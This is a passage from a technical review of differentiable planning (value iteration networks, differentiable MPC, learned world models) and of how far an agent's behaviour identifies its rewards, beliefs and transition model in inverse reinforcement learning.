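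The rewards come from a separate set of expert demonstrations. The planner runs value iteration with the current rewards, averages the Q-values over the position estimate, and turns the averages into action probabilities. Training changes the rewards to make the expert's actions more probable.

As in Rust's bus study, recorded outcomes determine the transition model and the expert's decisions determine the learned rewards, so an expert with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics would distort those rewards.

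In a simulated navigation task, Shankar and colleagues planned with the learned models and counted how often the chosen action matched the one from the original model. With transitions learned by the network and the true reward, 95.6% of actions matched, compared with 83.6% when transitions were estimated by counting observed moves. When the robot could observe its position exactly, counting did almost as well as the network, at 96.6% against 96.9%, so the network's advantage came from handling noisy observations. The result also depended on teacher forcing, which feeds the observed position into the next training step instead of the network's own estimate. Without it, an inaccurate early model blurred the estimate more at every step, and accuracy was 21.1%.

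The rewards were much harder to learn. With both parts learned, only 65.1% of actions matched the original policy's, although the learned policy earned just 10.7% less expected reward. Supplying the true transition model didn't help, as 63.5% of actions matched. One possible reason is that the update rule changes the reward only where the robot is estimated to be when it chooses. It leaves out the effect of later rewards on earlier choices, which is the last term in Herman and colleagues' recursion. These tests measured agreement with the original policy and did not involve a new agent, although Shankar and colleagues describe their models as transferable across environments and agents.

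*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) also combines convolutional value iteration with a position estimate. It has one set of transition kernels for tracking the position and another for planning.

### Continuous control

Cars, drones and robot arms have continuous states and actions, which suit neither tables nor grids. Engineers often control them with model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, the controller finds the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over a short horizon, applies the first action, and replans from the new state. Cost is the negative of reward, and the transition model is a function $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ of the current state $x_t$ and action $u_t$.

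Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, showed how to compute gradients through such a controller without unrolling its solver. The simplest case is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The best plan then satisfies a set of linear equations, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions:

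$$Kz=-q.$$

Here $z$ contains the planned states and actions, along with a multiplier for each time step that measures how the total cost would change if the state at that step shifted slightly. The matrix $K$ holds the quadratic costs and the dynamics, and $q$ holds the remaining terms. To find how a training loss $\ell$ depends on the parameters, the program solves

$$Kd=-\nabla_z\ell.$$

The backward pass has the same matrix as the forward pass, so it is another LQR problem and can reuse most of the forward pass's computation. Combining $d$ with the plan gives the gradients for every cost and dynamics parameter.

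Real machines rarely have linear dynamics, so the solver approximates the problem as an LQR around the current plan, improves the plan, and repeats until the plan stops changing. The backward pass differentiates the last approximation. If an action is at its limit, its derivative with respect to the parameters is zero, because an engine already at full thrust generally stays there when the parameters change slightly.

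As with implicit differentiation of value iteration, the backward pass takes the same time however many iterations the solver needed, but the plan must have converged. According to Amos and colleagues, it often fails to converge when a neural network supplies the dynamics. The gradients are then usually wrong, and unrolling the solver is a reasonable alternative.

#### What the imitation experiments recovered

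Amos and colleagues first tested whether a learner could recover an expert's linear dynamics from its actions alone. The learner and the expert used the same known cost, three-dimensional states and actions, and a horizon of five steps. From eight random starting points, half of the runs found the true dynamics. The others got stuck in local minima, where no small change improved the imitation, and ended up with dynamics far from the true ones.

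A one-step example can show how this happens. Suppose an action $u$ moves a machine from $x$ to $x+bu$, and the cost is $(x+bu)^2+u^2$. The best action is $u=-kx$, where

$$k=\frac{b}{1+b^2}.$$

An expert with $b=0.5$ has $k=0.4$. A learner that starts at $b=0.8$ and takes small gradient steps will reach $b=0.5$. One that starts at $b=3$ will stop at $b=2$, which also gives $k=0.4$, so it imitates the expert perfectly with a control effect four times too strong. A learner that starts at $b=-3$ has the direction of the control backwards and never reaches the solution. Its gradient makes $b$ ever more negative, because a stronger control effect requires smaller actions, and small actions in the wrong direction match the expert better than large ones.

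The next experiments used two standard control problems, a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. For the pendulum, the unknown dynamics parameters were its mass, its length and the strength of gravity. For the cart and pole, they were the mass of each, the pole's length and the strength of gravity. In both problems, the unknown cost parameters were a goal state and the weights on the distance from it.

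Differentiable MPC was tested on imitating an expert when the dynamics, the cost, or both were unknown. In nearly every case, it imitated the expert much better than a general neural network trained on the same data. When only the dynamics were unknown, learning them from the expert's actions gave imitation as good as system identification, the usual method of fitting dynamics to observed next states. Learning the cost's goal and weights at the same time was unstable, so training alternated between them every ten passes through the data.

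Amos and colleagues write that they recovered the true cost and dynamics in "many cases", but for these tasks they report imitation losses, not errors for each parameter, and different parameters can give the same low loss. The angle of a pendulum driven by a torque depends only on gravity divided by length and on mass times length squared. Doubling gravity and length while quartering the mass therefore leaves the motion unchanged, so gravity, length and mass can't all be recovered from actions or observed states.

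In a final experiment, the expert's pendulum had friction and a wind force that the learner's model could not represent. System identification predicted the next states slightly better, but the model trained through the planner imitated the expert better. When no available model is correct, training through the planner leaves errors that matter less for the actions. This helps with control but makes the fitted parameters harder to interpret as physical quantities.

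Later work often uses differentiable MPC to learn costs while keeping the dynamics fixed. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) assumes the vehicle's dynamics are known and puts differentiable MPC at the end of a neural network, which supplies the costs and targets. It solves large batches of control problems on GPUs, though this still takes more computation than running an ordinary network. *Imperative MPC* (2025) uses differentiable MPC to keep a drone at the right angle in flight.

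### Searching for a shortest path

When moves are known and deterministic, planning means finding the lowest-cost path. Search algorithms such as A\* can do this while examining only the promising states, which suits large maps. *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations* (Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, 2020) trained a cost function through such a search. For each available action, the planner finds the lowest-cost path that starts with it, then converts the total costs into action probabilities with an exponential formula, as in soft value iteration.

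The gradient of the total cost with respect to the cost of a move is 1 if the lowest-cost path includes that move and 0 otherwise, so the program needs only the final paths to compute it, not the steps of the search. Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov used this gradient to teach a simulated car to follow traffic rules, based on its observations of cars, pavements and road lanes.

This design can't learn a transition model, and a move that isn't on any lowest-cost path receives no gradient, even if it belongs to a route with only a slightly higher cost. *Path Planning using Neural A\* Search* (2020) trains a network to produce a "guidance map" that steers the search, by comparing the squares explored with a correct path. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026) plans the steps of tasks shown in instructional videos, using a differentiable form of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence. It did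 better than a model with the same architecture and number of parameters trained without this planning layer.

### Long plans and unstable training

With 3-by-3 kernels, information moves only one square per pass, so a value iteration network with $K$ passes can't connect a choice to a goal much more than $K$ moves away. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) measured how $K$ affects performance on 15-by-15 mazes. The network found the shortest path from 56% of positions with 5 passes, 93% with 20, and 71% with 30. Larger kernels carry information further per pass, but they made training less stable, and some runs with large kernels and many passes diverged.

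The instability arises because backward passes repeatedly multiply the gradient by the kernel weights. If the weights for each action sum to 0.9, a signal from 60 moves away shrinks to 0.2% of its original size. If they sum to 1.1, 600 passes can multiply it by about $7\times10^{24}$. Gradients can vanish or explode with unconstrained kernels, but they can only vanish in soft value iteration with valid probabilities and $\gamma<1$.

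Lee and colleagues replaced the value iteration network's convolution and maximum with a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, whose gates control how much stored information passes from one step to the next. Their gated planner found shortest paths from 99.2% of positions, compared with 93.9% for the best value iteration network. It reached 95% within five passes through the training data, while the value iteration network never did. But the LSTM has no separate transition model or reward to extract and reuse with another planner.

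The gated planner's lead was larger with less training data, which is surprising because a built-in planning procedure should help most when data are scarce. Lee and colleagues suggested that the procedure might not help at all, or that training problems might hide its benefits. One of their experiments supports the second explanation. They built a network that predicts a separate kernel for every square from the map, so it could represent exact value iteration with walls. Exact value iteration with 20 passes scored 94.2%, but the trained network averaged only 75.1%, so training failed to find a solution the network could represent.

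Wang, Wu and colleagues later trained a similar design successfully. Their planner also predicts a kernel for every square, but it forces the weights of each kernel to be positive and sum to 1. Without this constraint, the gradients exploded and the planner failed on every task. They also apply the loss to every tenth pass from the point where the planner should already have the right answer, which is after 50 passes if the shortest path in a training maze has 50 moves. This gives the gradient a much shorter route back to the early passes. Applying the loss to every pass, including those too early to have an answer, was worse than applying it only at the end.

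With these changes, they trained a planner with 5,000 passes. On 100-by-100 mazes, it reached the goal in 89% of tasks that needed between 1,200 and 1,800 moves, while the earlier planners always failed, even at their best depth of 600 passes. On 35-by-35 mazes with paths of 100 to 200 moves, it succeeded in over 99.9% of tasks, compared with 0.4% for the gated planner. This is good evidence that a planner close to real value iteration can outperform a general network once its training is stable. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new loss requires the shortest path length for every training example. The experiments measured only navigation, so they don't establish that the learned weights, which now have the form of probabilities, match the true transition probabilities.

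Deeper planners also need more memory to train. With 600 passes on 35-by-35 mazes, training used 4.2 GB of graphics memory for the original value iteration network, 53 GB for the new planner, and 182 GB for the gated planner. Implicit differentiation avoids storing the passes and can make training more stable. In the robot-arm tests on 18-by-18 maps, Zhao and colleagues tested a value iteration network with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry. It averaged 55% success with unrolling, because some runs diverged, and 99.6% with implicit differentiation.

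### Gradients through a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, often based on video. Because the network is differentiable, a planner can use gradients to improve a sequence of actions. GRASP, a planner that Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, does this with a trained world model. It doesn't update the model, but its results are relevant to anyone who wants to backpropagate through a learned transition model.

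A planner can run the model forward through the whole plan, measure the distance between the final state and the goal, and backpropagate to the actions, but over long plans this is slow and often gets stuck. GRASP instead optimizes the intermediate states along with the actions. It starts with a rough guess at each state and reduces the gap between that guess and the model's prediction from the previous state and action. The model can then compute all the predictions in parallel, and random noise in the guessed states helps the planner escape local minima.

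Adjusting the states creates a new problem, because the gradient can lead directly to meaningless states where the model's predictions are wrong. Psenka and colleagues give examples in which the agent is far from the goal, but a tiny change to the state makes the model predict that it will arrive in one step without doing anything. Tiny changes to a picture can likewise completely change an image classifier's output.

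GRASP therefore stops gradients through the world model's state inputs and differentiates only with respect to the action. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, this raised the success rate for 40-step plans from 46.6% to 59.0%.

Stopping these gradients also removes useful information, because an early action affects later steps only through the states in between. Psenka and colleagues prove that if all the best solutions to a differentiable loss are physically consistent plans, the loss must depend on the state gradients. GRASP compensates by rewarding progress towards the goal at every step. After every 100 updates, it briefly switches to ordinary backpropagation through the whole plan. Without this full backpropagation, success fell to 1.6%, so the state gradients are still necessary even though they are unreliable.

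With 80-step plans, GRASP succeeded in 10.4% of trials, compared with 6.4% for ordinary gradient descent and 2.8% for a standard method that samples many plans and refines the best. These rates measure success inside the learned world model, not in the actual task.

GRASP's solution would be hard to use when training a transition model through a planner. With the state gradients stopped, each prediction would receive gradients only from its own step, so an error that matters ten steps later would not be corrected. The problem GRASP addresses is also most likely with large networks that process images. A transition table or a three-parameter pendulum model has far less room for meaningless states that happen to reach the goal.

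### A comparison of the designs

A researcher who wants to explain a demonstrator's behavior needs parameters that can be interpreted outside the planner. Exact soft value iteration provides them, and so does differentiable MPC when its parameters are physical quantities such as mass. If the planner only has to act well, unconstrained kernels or a gated network may be enough.

| Problem | Planner | What training can adjust | Main cost | Typical failure |
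|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few enough states for a table | Exact soft value iteration | Every transition probability and reward | Grows with the square of the number of states | Little evidence about rarely visited states |
| Grid maps with short paths | Value iteration network | Reward network, shared kernels and final layer | Memory for $K$ passes | Too few passes, or unstable training with many |
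| Grid maps with uncertain position | Recurrent convolutional planner | Transitions from observations, rewards from demonstrations | Two kinds of training data | Inaccurate rewards |
| Grid maps where only the actions matter | Gated path planning network | A general update with no separate transition model or reward | Very high memory use | Long paths |
| Grid maps with very long paths | Value iteration network with a kernel for each square | Rewards and local transitions for each map | Thousands of passes | Exploding gradients if the kernels are unconstrained |
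| Continuous control | Differentiable MPC | Parameters of the cost and dynamics | Solving a control problem for every decision | Local minima, or wrong gradients if the plan has not settled |
| Large maps with known, deterministic moves | Differentiable shortest-path search | Costs only | A search for every decision | No gradient for moves off the cheapest paths |
| Planning with an already trained world model | GRASP | Nothing in the model, only the plan | Many updates for each plan | Low success on long plans |

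## What an agent's behaviour can and cannot determine

In the earlier example of a choice between a safe payment of 1 and a prize $r$ won with probability $p$, every pair with $pr=2$ predicts 73.1% risky choices. A demonstrator who expects to win half the time and values the prize at 4 behaves like one who is certain of winning a prize worth 2. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so a better optimiser wouldn't help distinguish them. The choices do imply that the prize is worth at least 2, since $p$ can't exceed 1.

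The pairs give different predictions when the task changes. Suppose failure now carries a penalty of 3 and the demonstrator knows it, so that the risky action is worth $pr-3(1-p)$. The pair $(0.5,\,4)$ then predicts 37.8% risky choices, while $(1,\,2)$ still predicts 73.1%, because the penalty never applies when winning is certain. Transferring only the reward can also produce wrong predictions. If there is no penalty and the chance of winning becomes a known 0.8, a prize worth 4 predicts 90.0% risky choices and a prize worth 2 predicts 64.6%.

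A second task with a known prize of 3 can separate the pairs. A demonstrator who believes $p=0.5$ takes the risk 62.2% of the time, and one who believes $p=1$ takes it 88.1% of the time. An analyst who observes 62.2% can infer $p=0.5$, then use the original task to find $r=4$. This assumes that the demonstrator's belief about winning is the same in both tasks, and that the analyst already knows the temperature and the value of the safe payment.

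### Rewards when the transition model is known

Reward inference is easier to analyse if the analyst knows the demonstrator's transition model, discount factor and temperature, and has seen enough choices to know the policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that could then have produced the policy:

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

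Here $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each choice of $v$ gives a reward that reproduces the policy.

To check this, take one of these rewards and guess that the value of each state is $v(s)$. The Q-value is the reward plus the discounted average of the next state's value, which cancels the reward's last term and leaves $Q(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. The log-sum-exp of these Q-values is $v(s)$, because the action probabilities sum to 1. The guess therefore satisfies the equation for soft value iteration, which has only one solution, and the resulting policy is $\pi$. The formula also covers every reward that produces $\pi$, because any such reward has a value function, and using that function as $v$ gives back the reward.

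An agent's behaviour shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknown rewards and only 30 independent choice probabilities, so one number per state is left undetermined. An unknown discount factor adds one more. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) finds that a problem with $J$ states needs at least $J+1$ extra restrictions.

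A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals even less, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour (Amin and Singh, 2016, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Two rewards that fit the same policy always differ by $v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')$ for some $v$, a difference known as potential-based shaping. This difference does not affect predictions of behaviour as long as the transition model stays the same. For example, if a city adds a known toll to a road, every reward that fits the old routes predicts the same new routes, because adding the toll to two such rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged. The same holds if the city closes a turning, which removes an action.

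If the transition model changes from $P$ to $P'$, the difference no longer cancels. The analyst's planner then behaves as if the demonstrator received an extra reward of

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P'(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big]\,v(s').$$

This extra reward is zero if $v$ is constant, but otherwise it can be large, as a case below shows.

### Why any transition model can fit

The check above works for any valid $P$, whether or not the demonstrator believes it. An analyst who doesn't know the believed dynamics can therefore pick any transition model $\hat P$ and any $v$, and the reward

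$$\hat R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

will reproduce the behaviour exactly. Setting $v$ to zero gives the logarithm of the action probabilities, which fits every transition model at once. A more revealing choice is the demonstrator's own value function $V$. If $R$ and $P$ are the demonstrator's actual reward and believed dynamics, the formula becomes

$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big]\,V(s').$$

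When the substitute model sends an action somewhere worse, the substitute reward makes up the difference immediately.

On the three-by-three grid, with $\gamma=0.9$ and ordinary value iteration, going up from the square above the start leads to a square worth 0.9, and going down leads back to the start, worth 0.729. A demonstrator who believes that the two keys are swapped, so that "up" moves the agent down, will still press "up" if pressing it earns a bonus of $0.9\times(0.9-0.729)=0.154$ and pressing "down" incurs an equal penalty. With similar adjustments in the other squares, every Q-value and every choice stays the same.

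The two explanations imply different behaviour if someone actually swaps the keys and tells the demonstrator. A demonstrator who only wants to reach the goal will start pressing "down", while one who already thought the keys were swapped and enjoys pressing "up" will keep pressing "up".

More demonstrations of the same task can't remove this ambiguity. With ten states and four actions, the transition model alone has 360 free probabilities, and the policy still supplies only 30 numbers. But the construction depends on letting the reward vary freely with state and action. Also, although every transition model has a matching reward, some rewards have no matching transition model, which is why the risky prize could not be worth less than 2.

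### Narrowing down the reward

A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. On the grid, this rules out the swapped keys. At the start square, a swapped "up" would push the agent against the bottom edge, and "left" already pushes it against the side. Both would leave the agent in the same place with the same reward, so a demonstrator who believed the keys were swapped would press "up" and "left" equally often. A demonstrator who presses "up" more often can't believe the keys are swapped.

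Even if the analyst knows the transition model, the restriction isn't always enough to recover the reward. A state-only reward exists only if some $v$ satisfies

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a_0)\big]\,v(s')$$

for every state and action, where $a_0$ is a fixed comparison action. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is then identifiable, up to an added constant, if constant functions are the only ones that make the right-hand side zero everywhere. When moves are deterministic, this has a simple interpretation. Two states are linked if one move from some state can lead to either of them, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

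A chessboard on which every move goes to a neighbouring square fails this test. Each move changes the colour of the square the agent is on, so no link connects white squares to black ones. Adding $c$ to the reward on every white square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ on every black square therefore does not change the agent's behaviour. If the agent can also stay on a square, for example by bumping into an edge, that square becomes linked to its neighbours and the ambiguity disappears.

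State-only rewards don't solve the joint problem, in which the transition model is also unknown. In the risky choice, the reward already depends only on the outcome, but a change in $p$ can still be offset by a change in $r$ without changing the agent's behaviour.

#### An action of known reward

Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, such as doing nothing. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this identifies all the other rewards if the transition model and discount factor are known. Kang gives the proof in three steps, here with a temperature of 1 and an anchor reward of zero. The action probabilities give the differences between Q-values within each state. The anchor action $a_s$ then gives an equation in which only the values are unknown,

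$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s')-\log\pi(a_s|s),$$

and because $\gamma<1$, this has exactly one solution. With the values known, the analyst can compute every Q-value and subtract the discounted future to get the rewards.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and says it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because a wrong anchor doesn't affect the fit but can ruin predictions when the environment changes. Suppose a person in a cold room can either wait, with a reward of −1 per step, or leave, with a one-off reward of −2. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a temperature of 1, the person leaves with probability 57.5% at each step. An analyst who assumes that waiting has a reward of 0 will match this behaviour exactly by setting the reward for leaving to +8.

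Now suppose the door is jammed and the person knows it. Trying to leave still carries a penalty of 2, but the person stays in the room. The true reward predicts that the person will try to leave 26.9% of the time. The analyst's reward predicts more than 99.9%, because it treats the person's dislike of waiting in the cold as a liking for opening doors.

#### More than one environment or discount factor

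Watching the person after the door jams would expose the error. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for two agents with the same reward but different transition models or discount factors. If two rewards both explain both agents, the difference between those rewards must be a shaping term for each of them, so

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

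for every state and action. If this is possible only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant, the reward is identifiable up to an added constant. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so two sufficiently different environments are typically enough. Amin and Singh study how an experimenter can choose the environments, which matters for making rewards transferable.

Demonstrations under different discount factors can identify the reward because the discount factor changes how much the future counts but not the immediate reward. A deadline can have a similar effect. As it approaches, the demonstrator has less future to consider, so the policy changes while the reward stays the same. In either case, the equations need to be well conditioned so that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the reward. Two nearly identical environments might identify the reward in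 theory but be useless with real data.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows which transition model each demonstrator uses. Otherwise, every new environment may add another unknown model.

#### Known rewards and partly known beliefs

When the reward is known, an agent's choices can instead provide evidence about its beliefs. Rawat and Rust's example of professional tennis players also relied on reasonable restrictions on the form of those beliefs. These restrictions matter because a transition model has many more unknowns than a policy has numbers. In the risky choice with a known prize, the agent's belief is easy to infer only because $p$ is the single unknown.

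Econometricians have recovered agents' beliefs under other restrictions. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method by An, Hu and Xiao that recovers subjective beliefs in problems with a final period if the rewards and the believed transition probabilities stay the same over time. For problems with no final period, they also assume that the agent's beliefs about one of the state variables are correct. The survey also reports significant evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs in a dynamic game, where a firm's payoffs depend on its rivals' actions. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effect of competition much too small.

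### When the planner is also unknown

The results so far assume a known planner, usually soft value iteration. But people depart from rational planning in systematic ways, and an analyst may not know how. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, and ask what one can infer about the reward from the policy.

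An agent's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs the observed policy. Unlike the ambiguities above, this one remains even if the analyst sees how the agent would act in every environment.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. They then construct some absurd explanations that are very short:

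- The person has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that simply outputs the observed policy.
- The person cares only about immediate reward and gets 1 for doing whatever they in fact do.
- The person tries to minimise immediate reward and gets −1 for doing whatever they in fact do.

Each program needs little more than a description of the policy. Any correct explanation must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than these programs.

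A more troubling alternative reverses the sign of every reward in the correct explanation and adds a planner that reverses the signs back before planning. It is about as simple as the original, but it describes an agent that wants the opposite and is exactly as bad at getting what it wants as the original agent is good. In the risky choice, this agent values the prize at −4 and the safe payment at −1, and tends to choose the option it values less. It takes the risk 73.1% of the time, or 37.8% if failure has a reward of −3, which the agent counts as +3. The original demonstrator takes the risk at the same rates, and no new task can separate the two explanations.

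The choice between them doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two physical theories that always make the same predictions. The choice matters a great deal when a machine helps someone by maximising the recovered reward, because if that reward has the wrong sign, the machine will work against them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about regret, the gap between the reward that a policy collects and the most it could have collected. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some possible reward for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. The person's behaviour can't rule out that reward without assumptions about the planner.

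The result that every reward fits some planner is trivial to prove. The argument about simplicity is weaker, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human would be much longer than the absurd ones, since it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, because it compares the correct explanation only with its sign-reversed version.

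Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, which would exclude the three explanations in the list. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a combination could still meet this requirement, because using one explanation in half of the states and another in the rest can spread the complexity between planner and reward. The requirement also wouldn't obviously exclude the reversed signs.

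A better reply is to state the assumptions about the planner openly. Soft value iteration excludes the reversed signs by assuming that people choose better actions more often. Some researchers assume a specific bias, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and infer its strength along with the preferences. A third approach starts with a flexible planner that is roughly rational and adjusts it during training. Armstrong and Mindermann favour this kind of solution. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. This seems right, and it means that we can trust a recovered reward only as much as we trust the assumption about how the person plans.

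In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, the problem arises even without irrationality. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. Opposite goals combined with opposite beliefs produce the same action. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help, though they caution that interpreting her behaviour there also takes assumptions. Inspecting her decision procedure might also help, if the analyst knew what its parts stood for.

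### Transition models from agents with known goals

Behaviour can determine a transition model if the analyst knows what the agent is trying to do and can see it pursue enough different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that accept goals as instructions. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must observe the state fully.

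In this theorem, a goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking a particular action there, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem requires the agent's chance of achieving each goal to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. It doesn't depend on the agent's design or training.

The proof offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals and infers from its action which one is more achievable. For example, an agent might have to choose between making an action produce a certain outcome at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts and making it do so more than $k$ times. If the outcome has a probability of 0.3 and $n$ is 100, a competent agent will switch from one goal to the other when $k$ is around 30. Repeating this for different values of $k$ gives an estimate of the probability, with an error of at most

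$$\big|\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s'|s,a)\,\big(1-P(s'|s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.106 at $n=50$ and 0.033 at $n=500$. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error scales as $O(\delta/\sqrt n)+O(1/n)$. The relative error can be larger for rare outcomes. At $n=500$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound for a probability of 0.01 is 0.007, or two-thirds of the probability.

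Richens and colleagues emphasise that the proof needs competence at only $n$ composite goals, not every possible one. Those $n$ goals test a single transition, so a full model takes many more. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so with $n=50$ goals for each, a full model takes 100,000 goals.

An agent must plan ahead for its behaviour to reveal the transition model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve with its next action, even its optimal policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Perfect reliability matters less for recovering the model. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so their theorem for agents that plan ahead gave no useful bound. A simplified version of their method still recovered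 the transition model with a low average error, which fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the length of the sequences the agents had learned to handle.

The theorem's procedure recovers the true dynamics because an agent that succeeds at so many goals can't be far wrong about them. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent's actions are close to optimal according to its own transition model. The same procedure then recovers that model instead, with the same error bound. This variant is closer to explaining a demonstrator's behaviour, but the analyst still has to set the goals.

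#### Recovering transitions from Q-values

Far fewer goals are needed if the analyst can see the agent's Q-values as well as its actions. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, assume that the analyst knows the Q-values, policy and reward for each goal $g$, and that rewards depend on the next state. The Q-value is then an average over next states,

$$Q(s,a,g)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,M(s',g),\qquad M(s',g)=r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g).$$

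Everything here is known except $P$, and each goal gives one linear equation for each state and action. The number of goals needed depends on how many next states are possible:

| Transitions in a finite environment | Goals sufficient for almost all rewards |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| At most $N$ known next states for each action | $N-1$ |
| At most $N$ unknown next states for each action | $2N-1$ |
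| Any next state possible | As many as there are states |

On the slippery grid, an action either works or leaves the agent in place. If the analyst knows these are the only two outcomes, one goal is enough. Otherwise, the general result requires three goals.

One goal suffices for deterministic moves because the analyst can look up which next state has the right value. Adamczyk (2025) proposed the same idea in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, and proved that it still works when the value function has errors of up to about 0.24 times the smallest gap between two states' values at $\gamma=0.9$. The lookup fails when two states have equal values, as with the squares above and to the right of the start on the three-by-three grid. A second goal in the top-left corner would give those squares different values. Letcher and colleagues show that adding random noise to the rewards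 also makes such equal values differ.

Varying the discount factor is not a substitute for varying the goal. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct environments where the Q-values for a single reward do not determine the transition model, even when they are known for every policy and every discount factor. Transition models are harder to identify than rewards in this respect, since a second discount factor can be enough to recover a reward.

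Real Q-values contain errors. Suppose that, for each state and action, the errors add up to at most $\epsilon$ across all goals. If the goals give enough independent equations, the recovered probabilities for each state and action have a total error of at most

$$\lVert M^+\rVert_1\,(1+\gamma m)\,\epsilon,$$

where $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of values $M(s',g)$ and $m$ is a constant. The size of $M^+$ is what matters in practice, because it becomes large when different goals provide nearly the same information. No method can guarantee a worst-case error below $(1+\gamma)\epsilon/2$. The bound is simpler when there is one goal for reaching each state and all the Q-values describe the same policy. It is then $4\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ for $\epsilon<0.5$, or about 0.04 when $\epsilon=0.01$. For deterministic moves, sufficiently small errors do no harm at all, but recovery is no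 longer guaranteed once $\epsilon$ reaches half the smallest total difference between two states' values across the goals.

The experiments needed fewer goals than the theory requires for continuous states. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions and extracted a transition model from its Q-values. The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the transition model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at reaching a target speed, although the agent had been trained only to reach positions.

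In another test, a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill. One agent was trained on position goals and another on speed goals, and the models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents had evidently encoded much the same information. This similarity also suggests that most of the models' error came from something the two runs shared, such as the training data or the extraction method.

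#### A single demonstrator with unknown goals

These results are consistent with the ambiguity derived earlier because they rely on information that a single demonstrator doesn't provide. Richens and colleagues require an agent that will pursue thousands of goals chosen by someone else. Letcher and colleagues require Q-values, but a person's choices reveal only the differences between Q-values within a state. Both also need to know the goals. With one policy and an unknown reward, the reward $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ still fits the policy perfectly under every transition model, however skilled the demonstrator is.

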